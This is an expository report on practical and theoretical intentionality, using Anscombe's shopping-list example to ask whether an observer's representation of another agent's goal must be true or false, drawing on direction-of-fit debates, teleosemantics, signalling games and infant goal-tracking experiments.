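# Practical and Theoretical Intentionality: Must an Observer's Representation of Another Agent's Goal Be True or False?

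## The agent's goal and the observer's account of it

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about or directed at something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a hope of seeing Paris is about Paris. The content of such a state is what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* credits Franz Brentano with bringing the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century. It derives the word from the Latin *tendere*, which suggests a mind aimed at things like a drawn bow. Sentences, pictures and lists also have intentionality when people use them to convey what they have in mind.

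Some of these states serve to bring something about. A man who intends to buy butter represents an outcome, his buying butter, and the intention is fulfilled if he buys some. This kind of directedness is called practical intentionality here. Other states serve to fit how things already are, and their directedness is theoretical. An observer who takes the man to be after butter seems to have a theoretical state, because the observer can be wrong about him. Must the observer's state be true or false, as a belief is, or could a weaker state serve the same purpose? The question comes up in the philosophy of action, developmental psychology, the neuroscience of watching others act, and recent work on machines that infer goals.

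Intentional states can be about things that do not exist. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. Brentano's general point was that thinking of something requires the thinker to exist, but not the object of the thought. Goals depend on this, because when the man sets out for the shops to buy butter, the purchase has not yet happened and may never happen.

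The everyday words "intention" and "intentional" are easily confused with the technical term "intentionality". An intention is only one kind of mental state that has intentionality; beliefs, fears and loves have it too. People also call actions intentional, as when a schoolteacher asks a child whether it spilled the ink on purpose. Salice (2018), in *Practical Intentionality*, takes that example from J. L. Austin and points out that the two senses overlap, because an action is intentional in the everyday sense when something like a desire or an intention prompts and steers it, and that desire or intention is itself about something. The word "goal" is also ambiguous, since it can mean an outcome or a mental state. Sinigaglia and Butterfill (2016), in *Motor Representation in Goal Ascription*, use it only for the outcome to which an action is directed, and this report does the same. The man's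 goal is that he buys butter, and the intention that gives his shopping this goal is his goal state.

### The shopping list and the detective's record

The standard example of the difference between the two kinds of directedness comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. Suppose butter is on the man's list but he buys margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record, and she can correct it by changing the word.

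The shopping list has the same relation to the man's purchases whether he wrote it himself, and it expresses his intention, or his wife wrote it, and it works as an order. Anscombe adds that the disagreement between the list and the purchases must by itself constitute the mistake. A list can also be at fault in other ways. If it includes butter and the fridge at home is already full of butter, it would be sensible to rewrite the list, but the reason would be a fault in the plan rather than a mismatch with the purchases.

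The satisfaction conditions of a goal state, a desire or a command are what would have to happen for it to be fulfilled. The truth conditions of a belief or a statement are how things would have to be for it to be true. In the example, the man's intention is satisfied if he buys butter, and the detective's record is true if he bought butter, so the same event can matter to both. The intention and the record differ in what should change when there is a mismatch, and later philosophers have called this difference direction of fit. Michael Thompson, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), says that the shopper repairs a mismatch by changing the contents of the basket, while the detective repairs it by changing the list. Philosophers dispute how to analyse direction of fit. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect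 Exercises*, calls the idea hopeless but keeps Anscombe's contrast between a mistake in performance and a mistake in judgment, which is all the example requires.

Philosophers use the term "satisfaction" in different ways. John Searle, whose work made it common, applies "conditions of satisfaction" to both beliefs and intentions, which makes truth one kind of satisfaction. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, argues that a state's truth conditions should be distinguished from its conditions of satisfaction. Here, "satisfaction" applies to goal states, desires and commands, and "truth" applies to beliefs and statements.

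The man's intention is neither true nor false, although if he says "I am going to buy butter" and then buys margarine, there is a sense in which what he said was false. Anscombe distinguishes two ways this can happen. He may have been lying and never had the intention, or he may have had it and failed to carry it out. Either way, the falsity belongs to a sentence in the future tense. An officer can also give an order in that form ("You will report at six"), and if the soldier stays in bed, nobody concludes that the order was false, only that it was unfulfilled. The same holds for an intention that the man fails to carry out.

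### Practical and speculative knowledge

Anscombe herself was interested in what the two lists show about knowledge. She held that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe themselves. She called this knowledge practical, in contrast with the speculative knowledge a detective gets by looking. *Understanding 'Practical Knowledge'*, by Schwenkler, contrasts this idea with a traditional picture on which knowledge is always receptive and reflects a world that exists independently of it. Anscombe instead followed Thomas Aquinas, and through him Aristotle, in holding that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". A man painting a wall yellow knows that he is doing so partly because his idea of what he is doing shapes what happens to the wall.

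The shopping list fits this account only in part. Moran (2004), in *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'*, observes that the list and the comparison with commands apply more directly to knowing what one is going to do than to knowing, without looking, what one is doing now, when that includes events beyond one's own body. Anscombe raised a related difficulty about a man who directs a building project from a distance. He knows what is being built because he gave the orders, but what does he know if nobody carries them out?

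The more important point for the question about observers is that Anscombe treats practical knowledge as knowledge, which requires truth. In another of her examples, someone hears a noise, calls out to ask what is going on, and gets the answer "Opening the window". Anscombe counts that answer as knowledge precisely because it is true that the window is getting opened. So an agent has an intention, which is neither true nor false, and also has states that are true or false about the agent's own action. The shopper might even be mistaken in a belief about his own goal, such as the belief that he is after butter and not just out for a walk. The distinction between the practical and the theoretical therefore applies within the agent's own mind as well as between the agent and the people watching.

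### Other uses of the labels

"Practical intentionality" and "theoretical intentionality", as a pair with exactly these meanings, do not seem to come from any one author. The first term has a longer history with other meanings. Salice uses it for the directedness of the states that prompt and accompany action, and traces the topic from Brentano to the early phenomenologists of Munich and Göttingen, among them Alexander Pfänder, Adolf Reinach, Max Scheler and Dietrich von Hildebrand, who wrote about it mostly between 1910 and 1916. They came to treat intentions as a different kind of state from desires, which Brentano had not done. He put desires in the same class as love and hate but kept judgments separate, because he held that only one of two opposed judgments about a thing can be correct, whereas a person can rightly love a thing fully and still rightly prefer something else. This contrast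 concerns how many attitudes can be correct and does not settle what would satisfy any of them.

Scholarship on Edmund Husserl uses the label "practical" more broadly. Berdaus (2018), in *Practical and Theoretical Character of Intentionality in Phenomenology*, discusses Nam-In Lee's proposal to interpret intentionality itself as practical, made up of acts of will that only practice can realise. Berdaus objects that intentionality is the common source of willing and of theoretical thought, and so cannot consist of willing alone. On Lee's usage, the detective's observations would presumably count as practical too, and the contrast between her and the shopper would disappear. The American philosopher Robert Brandom draws a different contrast, between practical intentionality, which an animal shows in dealing skilfully with the things around it, and discursive intentionality, which comes with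 using concepts and making claims. Here, "practical" and "theoretical" mark only what a state is for.

### The detective's guess

In Anscombe's example, a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. As far as the example goes, the detective has no view about what he set out to buy. We can add a third list to Anscombe's case, in which the detective writes down what she thinks is on the man's shopping list. The shopping list directs the purchases, the record describes them, and the guess describes the shopping list.

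Let the shopping list say butter throughout. The man may come home with butter or with margarine, and the detective may guess either.

| The man buys | The detective guesses | Is his goal state satisfied? | Is her guess true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| butter | butter | yes | yes |
| butter | margarine | yes | no |
| margarine | butter | no | yes |
| margarine | margarine | no | no |

Whether the man succeeds and whether the detective is right about his goal are separate matters, since all four combinations occur. Suppose he wants butter, but the shop has run out and he settles for margarine. If the detective guessed butter, she is still right. If she guessed margarine, she may take the margarine in his basket as proof, but her guess was about what he set out to buy. The man can correct his own failure by going back to exchange the margarine for butter, but this won't make her guess true.

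The guess is also different from a forecast. If the detective predicts that the man will buy butter and he buys margarine, her prediction is wrong even though she read his list correctly. Her forecast is like Kissine's example of a belief that it will rain tomorrow, where the believer takes the future as given and expects the belief to fit it. The forecast concerns the same event as the man's intention, but it is not a goal state because the detective is not trying to get him to buy anything.

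Let A be an agent and p an outcome. "A's goal is that p" is true if and only if A has a goal state directed at p, whether or not p comes about. The goal state itself is satisfied only if p comes about. The requirement for intentions is stricter. On Searle's account, which Salice adopts, an intention is satisfied only if the intention itself brings about the outcome. An inheritance from an unknown relative would satisfy a person's desire to become rich, but it would not fulfil an intention to become rich. An observer can therefore identify the right outcome but attribute the wrong kind of state to the agent.

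An observer's guess about the man's goal can be true only if he has that goal, but he can have the goal without anyone guessing it. If he is only out for a walk and has no list, on paper or in his head, then nothing he brings home counts as success or failure, and a guess that he is out to buy butter is false.

It also matters how the agent represents the outcome p. Oedipus intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father, though the man was his father and there was only one blow. The same is true of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ava, who believes that Hesperus is shining but does not believe that Phosphorus is, because she does not know that both names refer to one planet. It is therefore true to report that she believes Hesperus is shining, but false to report that she believes Phosphorus is. If the butter is the most fattening thing in the shop,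 a detective who writes that the man was trying to buy "the most fattening thing in the shop" may have identified the right packet and still be wrong about the man's goal.

The detective could often arrive at a true guess from the record of what the agent did. Anscombe remarked that anyone who wants to say true things about a man's intentions has "a strong chance of success" by mentioning what he actually did. She had in mind a witness in court, whose choice from the true descriptions of a man's behaviour would usually coincide with what the man himself could say he was doing. But the inference can fail even when the observer has missed nothing. In another of her examples, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. He may mean to poison the people inside, or he may know about the poison and say that he does not care and is only doing his job. His arm moves in the same way in both cases. Anscombe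 also asked whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying what they are, so a confession would not automatically close the matter.

The detective's record depends on some understanding of what people are trying to do. "He bought butter" means more than that a packet moved from a shelf to a bag and coins moved the other way. Anscombe compared "the stove is burning" with "the man is paying his gas bill", and held that many descriptions of what people bring about have the form of descriptions of carried-out intentions. A detective with no concept of buying as something people do on purpose could not have written Anscombe's second list.

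### Three claims about the observer

The detective's guess does not by itself show that every observer who takes someone to have a goal forms a belief about that person that is true or false. That inference conflates three claims that need separate support.

One claim is that the observer represents the same outcome as the agent. This claim is weak, because an observer can represent that outcome without attributing a goal to the agent. A woman in the next aisle with butter on her own list represents much the same kind of outcome as the man does, and she may never have noticed him. Sinigaglia and Butterfill hold that an observer who attributes a goal by representing it must represent an action, an outcome, and the relation that makes the outcome the goal of the action.

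Another claim is that the observer's representation is correct or incorrect depending on facts about the agent, so that it is incorrect if the agent has a different goal. This is true of the detective's guess, as the table shows. But a representation can be judged against facts without being a statement. A map can be more or less accurate about the streets it covers, and perhaps what an observer has in mind when watching someone reach for a packet is more like a map than a sentence.

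The remaining claim is that the observer must form a true-or-false proposition about the agent's mind. An observer who forms one has a representation whose correctness depends on facts about the agent, but it does not follow, without further argument, that every such representation involves a proposition of this kind. The claim also requires both that the observer form a true-or-false proposition and that it be about the agent's mind, and an observer could meet one requirement without the other. Sinigaglia and Butterfill point out that if goals are outcomes, it is at least coherent to suppose that some ways of attributing goals are more basic than attributing mental states. An observer might then think, truly or falsely, that this reaching is directed at getting the butter, without thinking about intentions.

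The strongest claim looks obvious in the detective's case because she writes things down. All three lists might consist of the single word "butter", which on its own is neither true nor false. In her guess, the word becomes true or false because she has written, or at least has in mind, the heading "This is what he wants to buy". It is an open question whether an infant, a monkey or a machine that tracks someone's goal needs anything that serves as that heading does. The detective's case is also easy because the man's list is on paper, so she could check her guess by looking over his shoulder. Most agents have no written list, and a guess about their goal can be true only if something in the agent plays the role that the list played for the shopper.

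## What makes an agent's inner state a representation of its goal

An agent with no written list can still have a goal if some state inside it has the same function as the shopper's list. Many inner states affect what an agent does without being about anything. A cramp can make a runner stop, but stopping does not fulfil the cramp. A goal state has satisfaction conditions, even when it causes something that does not satisfy them or causes nothing at all. Many philosophers have tried to explain this by direction of fit.

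### Direction of fit as a causal disposition

Michael Smith made the best-known attempt to turn the metaphor into a definition, to support his defence of the Humean view of motivation. On that view, as Law explains in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, beliefs never move anyone to act without a separate desire. Smith defended the view in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), and his later book *The Moral Problem* (1994) distinguishes beliefs from desires by how they respond to contrary appearances. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-p, while a desire that p tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to bring p about. If the shopper looks into his basket and sees no butter, a belief that it contains butter will usually disappear, but a desire for it to contain butter will send him back to the dairy shelf.

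Smith used the phrase "a perception with the content that not-p" to avoid a circular definition of belief. Someone who perceives that the road is wet already believes that it is wet, so a definition of belief that relied on perceiving that something is so would be circular. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that Smith's phrase avoids this circularity but gives wrong results. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle ahead on a hot day has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. The appearance would change the driver's belief only if the driver took it to be accurate, and taking it to be accurate is itself a belief. Counting only perceptions that the person treats as evidence does not help, since judging that something is evidence is also a belief.

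Sobel and Copp also describe ordinary people whom the test misclassifies. Fred sees black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain, but still believes that it will stay dry. Nothing Jim could perceive would tend to shake his belief that 2 + 2 = 4. Sue supports the 49ers only while they are winning, so her desire that they win disappears when she sees them losing, much as a belief would. Smith had suggested that betting also reveals desires, because someone who wants p will buy a ticket in a lottery with p as the prize. But Sue wants the 49ers to beat the other team in a contest, which no lottery can award as a prize.

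Lloyd Humberstone had already replied to the charge of circularity in 1992, arguing that Smith was not trying to define belief. Sobel and Copp disagree, because Smith presents his account as an answer to the question of what a desire is. They accept that a richer causal account might succeed if it distinguished beliefs from desires by a range of roles, such as the inferences they enter into. Smith left room for such an account by offering the perception test "very roughly" and as one difference among others. But the test alone cannot pick out goal states, and intentions pose a further problem for it. A new desire not to visit Paris tends to drive out an intention to visit it, so if any state that gives way to a contrary content counted as a belief, the intention would be a belief.

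### Direction of fit as a norm

Anscombe's example was about where the mistake lies, which suggests that direction of fit concerns what ought to happen more than what tends to happen. In Mark Platts's formulation, beliefs should change to fit the world, whereas "the world, crudely, should be changed to fit with our desires". Fred's case is consistent with this view, because a belief that survives good evidence against it can still be one he ought to have given up. It is harder to understand what it means to say that the world should change. If the shop has run out of butter, the shopper's intention is unfulfilled even though neither he nor the shop has done anything wrong. Searle speaks instead of "responsibility", which falls on the believer when a belief is false and on the world when a desire is unfulfilled. Kissine objects that this is only another metaphor. When one person wrongly believes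 that it will rain tomorrow and another vainly wants it to, the weather fails to match the belief and the desire in the same way, and calling the belief responsible in one case and the weather in the other does not explain the difference.

Humberstone looked for the source of the norm in the person's own mind. On his account, someone who believes p also intends not to believe p if p is false, and someone who wants p also intends that p come about. This is little help with goal states, since it explains them by more intentions. It also does not fit a smoker who wants a cigarette but intends not to have one. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, finds a problem in Humberstone's analysis similar to the standard objection to Smith's, and concludes that normative relations determine the difference between beliefs and desires.

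In Nick Zangwill's version, those relations hold between mental states. An experience that p would make it rational to believe p, and a desire that p would by itself make it rational to intend to bring p about. Sobel and Copp reply that the mirage raises the same difficulty, since it does not make it rational for the driver to believe there is a puddle. They also think this account reverses the order of explanation. Just as murder is wrong because of non-moral facts about the killing, in their view beliefs should fit the evidence because of what beliefs already are. A defender might say that norms do make some things what they are, as the rules of chess make a piece of wood a bishop. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) defends the normative reading as the way to preserve the direction-of-fit metaphor, though with the drawback for Humeans that their Kantian opponents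 can accept it too.

All these accounts start from a state with the content that p and address whether it is a belief or a desire. They do not explain how a state of the shopper's brain came to be about butter.

### The outcome a state is for

On the simplest explanation, a goal state is about whatever it causes, so the shopper's intention would be fulfilled by less money in his pocket and mud on his shoes as well as by butter in his bag. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* calls this problem "disjunctivitis", because the content of the state grows into a string of alternatives joined by "or". The proposed solution is to count only the effect that the state has the biological purpose of producing. In this sense, a thing has the purpose of doing B if it is there now because some past process selected things that did B. That process may be natural selection or learning, as when a pigeon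 learns to press a bar to get food. Whether training a language model would count is a further question.

This approach is called teleosemantics. Ruth Millikan adds that one mechanism produces a representation and another, its consumer, uses it to carry out a function of its own. A directive state's function is to cause its consumer to bring about some condition, and that condition is the state's content. In the shopper, the consumer would be whatever turns his intention into walking and reaching.

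Functions can supply satisfaction conditions because a thing can fail to do what it is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even though it cannot. Similarly, if the shop is shut, the shopper's intention still has the function of getting the shopper to buy butter. Functions therefore allow for failure, as the normative accounts were meant to, but without implying that the world ought to change, since defenders of teleosemantics hold that a statement about a function does not by itself entail that anyone ought to do anything.

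One objection is that natural selection never favoured buying butter. The usual reply is that selection favoured the ability to form desires of a certain type, and Millikan allows new items to derive their functions from the mechanisms that produce them. Another problem is deciding which effect of a desire counts as its goal, since buying butter leads to eating, eating helps people survive, and those who survive may have children. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* offers a partial answer. Desires vary so that actions can produce different results at different times, and people choose what to do by what they want, such as warmth or chocolate ice cream, not by what would spread their genes. Leaving descendants therefore can't be what distinguishes one desire from another. This answer is less help in choosing between successive effects, such as buying butter and having butter at home.

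On this theory, beliefs have no results of their own, and their normal purpose is to guide actions so that they satisfy whatever desires the person has. A belief's truth condition is the circumstance in which the actions it prompts would do that. The theory gives a special, additional purpose to beliefs that seem to serve a biological purpose even when false, such as a fighter's belief that he will not be hurt, which stops him from flinching. For the normal purpose, the belief must still be true. A coward who wants above all to stay unscratched, and goes into battle only because he believes he is safe, gets what he wants only if he is right.

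### When a directive state is a representation

Something can have a function without having content. The heart's function is to pump blood, but nobody thinks it represents the pumping of blood. This raises the question of what makes a state a representation at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, debates about teleosemantics have paid less attention to this question than to what determines a representation's content.

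Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks what makes a directive state a representation. She quotes Patrick Butlin's distinction between descriptive representations, which purport to show how things are and can be true or false, and directive ones, which specify what their consumer is to do and can be satisfied or unsatisfied. Her own term "directive state" is broader and covers anything that shapes what a system does, whether or not it represents. The challenge in her title comes from William Ramsey, who asked in 2007 what a state must do in a physical system to function as a representation. Ramsey wanted an answer that fits the things people ordinarily call representations, such as maps and hand signals, and that is neither too generous nor too strict. He thought an answer that counts anything that reliably responds to something would be too generous.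 For example, the immune system reliably responds to infections without representing them.

Ward's counterpart for action is a trigger, a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle tends to contract, but she denies that the firing is a command to contract. Blueprints and the footprints painted on the floor of an airport body scanner are directive representations in the ordinary sense. A good account should include them and exclude the neuron's firing.

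Ward finds that the existing answers to Ramsey were made for descriptive states. On some accounts, a representation tracks something in the environment, but a directive state need not do this, since the shopper, for example, has not bought the butter yet. On others, a representation stands in for something that a system is reasoning about, as when a person imagines packing a box before packing it. It is less clear what a directive state would stand in for. Ramsey suggested to Ward that a system might infer that the target is to be made like the stand-in, and she allows that this may be the best way to extend the idea. Tyler Burge and Nico Orlandi look for states that do not depend on any particular stimulus, as when someone sees an object as the same size while it moves away. This approach concerns a system's input, whereas a directive state matters for its output.

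Carolyn Price came closer to an answer in 2001. On one reading of her account, a system has directive content if its movements serve different functions on different occasions, as when a person raises an arm to greet a friend or to shade their eyes. Ward objects that a bacterium's flagellum moves it towards food at one time and away from danger at another, so the bacterium would have directive content however simple its internal workings were.

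In her own answer, Ward keeps Burge's idea that representations help to hold something constant while other things vary. For a directive state, the outcome stays the same and the behaviour varies. A directive state is a representation if and only if it contributes specifically to causing some outcome and could do so through different behaviours, making it "decouplable", in Ward's term, from any one of them. A state of the premotor cortex, a brain area involved in preparing movements, qualifies if it can produce grasping with different fingers and from different starting positions. So does the intention to get the last ingredient for dinner, which a person might carry out at the grocery store, at a neighbour's door or in the garden. The contribution must be specific because some states help with almost everything. The cerebellum keeps a person balanced while throwing a ball, but its states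 do not represent the throw. The state need only be able to work through different behaviours. A grasping state that has always produced the same movement still counts if it would produce another one after the loss of a finger.

The most serious difficulty is how to count behaviours. A heart can pump blood at 80 or 90 beats a minute, and if these are two behaviours, the heart seems to meet Ward's condition after all. Ward considers two replies. The first is that scientists might count behaviours as different only when the difference matters to what they are explaining, but then a state could be a representation for one explanation and not for another. The second is that two behaviours might differ only if the consumer of the state treats them differently, which risks circularity. She notes that accounts of perception have the same problem counting stimuli. Her condition would also disqualify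 many of the "motor commands" that neuroscientists describe, which she accepts because she thinks scientists ascribe such contents too freely.

Outcomes that nobody can bring about raise another problem. Anscombe imagined a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. Nothing he could do would get him any, so on a strict reading of Ward's causal condition, his intention seems not to represent what he is after. Ward notes that a teleosemantic version of her account could require the state to have the function of bringing about the outcome. That version would handle the case better, because a state can have a function it cannot fulfil.

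### A signal that could describe or direct

Even when an inner state does represent something, it can be hard to tell from a complete record of when it occurs and what follows whether it describes or directs. A simple example is the signalling game that David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969). The world is in one of two equally likely states, w1 or w2. A sender sees which, and sends message m1 or m2 to a receiver, who sees only the message and then performs act a1 or a2. Both players get 1 point if the act matches the state (a1 in w1, a2 in w2) and 0 otherwise. They do best if the sender sends m1 in w1 and m2 in w2, and the receiver answers m1 with a1 and m2 with a2. They do equally well if both swap the two messages.

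Before the message arrives, there is one bit of uncertainty about the state, because the two states are equally likely. The message removes that uncertainty, so it carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information about the state. The acts are also equally likely, and the message settles which one will follow, so it carries 1 bit about the act too. These figures don't show whether m1 means "the world is in w1" or "do a1".

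A difference between the two amounts of information would not settle whether the message describes the state or directs the act. If the receiver made a mistake one time in ten, regardless of the message, the information about the act would fall to about 0.53 bits while the information about the state stayed at 1. But the message could still be an order, since soldiers sometimes carry out orders incorrectly. An appeal to function does not obviously help, because the message contributes to the payoff both by matching the state and by producing the act. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) treats the meanings that evolve in such games as hybrids of assertions and directives. Some theorists accept this result and allow a representation to describe and direct at once.

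Lewis proposed to distinguish imperative from indicative signals by who has to deliberate. A signal is imperative if the sender must work out what to do and the receiver just does it, and indicative if the sender only passes on what it sees and the receiver has to work out what to do. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, applies this to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The call for a leopard usually sends them straight up trees, while the call for a snake makes them stand on two legs and look around. He then adds deliberation to the signalling game. In state w1 the players score only if the sender deliberates and the receiver does act a1 without deliberating, and in state w2 only if the receiver deliberates and then does act a2. When they coordinate perfectly, one message is imperative and the other indicative, although each still carries one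 bit of information about the state and one about the act.

Kevin Zollman objected in 2011 that an indicative should carry full information about the state but not about the act, and that an imperative should do the reverse. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, describes Zollman's game as having two receivers who must do different things. In state w1, the first should do a1 and the second a2, and in state w2 they should swap. The sender can achieve this in two ways.

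| | Messages to receivers 1 and 2 in w1 | Messages in w2 | Information about the state | Information about the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicative | m1, m1 | m2, m2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Imperative | m1, m2 | m2, m1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the indicative case, both receivers hear the same message and each knows its own part, so m1 leads to a1 in one and a2 in the other. In the imperative case, m1 always leads to a1, but the sender uses it in both states. The zeros depend on pooling the two receivers. Taken alone, the first receiver hears m1 only in w1 and always answers with a1, so the tie between state and act returns for that receiver. The same would be true of an intention with a single consumer inside one agent.

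Chen reports another objection to Huttegger's model, from Franke, that linguists do not identify imperatives by checking who deliberated. Huttegger uses "deliberation" for any processing that leads from information to an output, so his proposal concerns what signals do and does not depend on grammar. Chen's own model gives each message two parts. One part carries information about the world, and the other marks whether the receiver can decide what to do from that information alone or must combine it with something else it can see. Two messages can then have the same content but different force, like "The door is closed" and "Close the door". When simulated players reached one of the game's efficient arrangements, they divided the two parts cleanly about a third of the time.

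These tests seem to conflict with Ward's account, because they treat a signal as directive when the receiver needs to add nothing, whereas she requires a directive representation to leave the behaviour open. Ward replies that the signalling theorists assume that the signals are representations and ask only which kind. She adds that the tight connection may be between the signal and an outcome, not a particular movement. For example, the shopper's intention settles that he is to buy butter, but he still has to look for the shelf.

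## Tracking a goal without representing it as anyone's goal

As the shopper reaches towards the dairy shelf, a bystander may pick out the butter before his hand gets there. The detective's guess had a heading that connected the word "butter" with what the man wanted. In *Motor representation in goal ascription*, Sinigaglia and Butterfill argue that an observer can sometimes identify a goal without anything that works like that heading. In what they call functional goal ascription, the observer represents the outcome, and some process ensures that this outcome is a goal of the action. The process "captures" the relation between action and outcome, but nothing in the observer represents that relation. This report calls functional goal ascription "goal tracking". It uses "goal attribution" for what they call representational goal ascription, in which the observer, like the detective, represents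 the relation too.

Similarly, a weathervane's pivot and tail keep its arrow in line with the wind, although no part of the weathervane represents the relation between arrow and wind. By contrast, the woman in the next aisle with butter on her own list is not tracking the man's goal, because she would go on thinking about butter if he turned to the margarine.

### The prediction-and-weakening loop

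The process that Sinigaglia and Butterfill propose uses the observer's own motor system, which can represent outcomes such as grasping a packet as well as movements of the joints. It is a loop with four steps:

1. The observer's motor system represents an outcome, such as grasping the butter.
2. This representation sets off a planning-like process, which works out what movements would bring about the outcome.
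3. The process generates expectations about how the hand will move and what the movement will look and sound like.
4. If the movement fails to meet these expectations, the representation of the outcome becomes weaker.

Suppose the butter is on the left of the shelf and a large tub of margarine is on the right. A bystander who represents grasping the butter will expect the man's hand to move left, with its grip narrowed to the width of a small packet. If the hand moves right and opens wide, the representation of grasping the butter weakens, but a representation of grasping the tub would survive. Sinigaglia and Butterfill have experimental support for planning-like processes in people who watch others act, but they offer the weakening step as a conjecture. The loop also explains how wrong candidates drop out, but not how the butter became a candidate.

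A failed prediction has a different effect in the person acting than in a bystander. If the man represents grasping the butter and his hand drifts to the right, the mismatch is a signal to correct the hand, whereas in the bystander it is a signal to change the represented outcome. This is close to Anscombe's contrast between a mistake in performance and a mistake in judgment, except that it happens within a second or so and involves no list.

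Facts about the man therefore correct the bystander's state, although its content is only the grasping of the butter and does not include the man, his action or the idea of a goal. Sinigaglia and Butterfill argue that no motor representation could include the idea of a goal. The observer would have to represent whatever gives the action its goal, whether that is an intention or the action's function, and motor representations represent neither.

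Like the single word "butter", the represented outcome is neither true nor false. The expectation that the hand will go left can be wrong, but it is only about a movement. The bystander can still be wrong by settling on an outcome that is not the man's actual goal, just as the map can be wrong about the streets without stating anything. The loop can correct this mistake only through the man's movements. If two goals lead to the same movements, as with Anscombe's man at the pump, no prediction fails and the loop gives the bystander no way to tell which goal the man has.

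### Infants watching a hand

In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward published a test of whether infants follow the goal of a reach. Infants watched an actor reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a bear next to a ball, until their interest fell, a procedure called habituation. The experimenter then swapped the toys, and the actor reached either along the old path to the new toy or along a new path to the old toy. Infants aged 6 and 9 months looked longer when she reached for the new toy. Longer looking suggests that infants find a change new or unexpected, so they had apparently picked up which toy she was after. Sinigaglia and Butterfill count this as research on goal tracking because it tests whether infants represent the right outcome, not whether they represent its relation to the reach.

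Woo, Liu and Spelke (2021), in *Open-Minded, Not Naïve*, write that many laboratories have replicated the finding. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) cite versions in which the agent picks the toy up, or in which the whole agent moves to it. But some recent results are less favourable. Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023), in *The pupil collaboration*, report a replication with thirty 9-month-olds, whose looking depended mainly on whether the hand took the familiar path, whichever toy it grabbed. They call this a familiarity effect. Longer looking at a familiar path would look like Woodward's result, since in her test the new toy always stood at the end of the old path. Their own test avoided this problem by including all four combinations of toy and position. Seven teams also analysed the recordings of the infants' pupils. Two found nothing significant, and the other five disagreed about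 the pattern.

Researchers have also measured where infants look before a hand arrives. A 2012 experiment by Cannon and Woodward found that 11-month-olds looked ahead to the old toy, but Ganglmayer (2019) could not replicate it. Infants did not flexibly anticipate the goal in any of Ganglmayer's experiments; they followed the path of the movement. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 76 studies and 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. It found that an event's visual and conceptual novelty each affect infants' looking. This supports the view that infants respond to more than surface changes, but it also means a longer look in Woodward's test could have more than one cause.

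### The teleological stance

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants understand actions through a principle of efficiency. In their best-known experiment, published with colleagues in 1995, 12-month-olds saw a small ball appear to jump over an obstacle as it approached a large ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants looked longer when the small ball still jumped than when it went straight across. A preference for new movements would have produced the opposite result, since the infants had already seen the jump.

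Newer data are consistent with this. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* describes a control experiment in which 24 12-month-olds watched an agent approach an object either directly or by an unnecessary detour. The infants looked longer at the detour. The Bayes factor was about 324, meaning the data were about 324 times as probable if infants found the detour unexpected as if they did not. Gergely and colleagues also reported in 2002 that 14-month-olds distinguished between an adult who switched on a light with her forehead while her hands were restrained and one who did so with her hands free.

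Gergely and Csibra call this way of understanding actions the teleological stance. Clarke, in *Goal Ascription for the A-rational*, quotes their view that infants must establish "a specific explanatory relation among three elements": the action, the constraints of physical reality, and the "goal state", their term for the outcome in the world rather than a state of the agent. An observer who knows the outcome and the constraints can predict an efficient action, and one who sees the action and the constraints can infer the outcome. Neither inference requires thinking about the agent's beliefs or desires.

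An infant who establishes that relation does more than track a goal. The thought that the ball jumped in order to reach the large ball, because a wall was in the way, is true or false, but it is about an action and its surroundings, not a mind. Sinigaglia and Butterfill nevertheless cite the 1995 experiment as research on goal tracking. The looking times fit both interpretations. An infant who only tracks the goal could represent contact with the large ball and predict the shortest path to it, and that prediction would fail when the ball jumped with no wall in the way.

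Clarke doubts that all goal ascription involves the sort of reasoning that Gergely and Csibra describe, in which any piece of information about the situation might matter. One reason is how quickly infants respond to other people's actions. A 2013 study by Reddy and colleagues found that 3-month-olds adjust their posture within about 100 milliseconds of the start of a caretaker's approach to pick them up, which is less than the 125 to 167 milliseconds that adults, by one estimate, take to identify a speech sound. Clarke suggests that systems like those of perception identify some goals, although he accepts that critics could say the infants are responding to simpler cues in the movement.

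### Infants who cannot yet reach

In Woodward's test, 3-month-olds, who cannot yet pick objects up, usually look equally long at the two kinds of reach. Liu (2019) describes the motor experience hypothesis, which holds that infants learn to understand other people's actions through their own. Sommerville and colleagues tested this in 2005 by giving 3-month-olds mittens covered in Velcro, so that a toy bear and a ball stuck to their hands on contact. Half of the infants had 200 seconds of this training before Woodward's test, and half had it afterwards. Only those who had trained first looked longer when the actor reached for the new toy.

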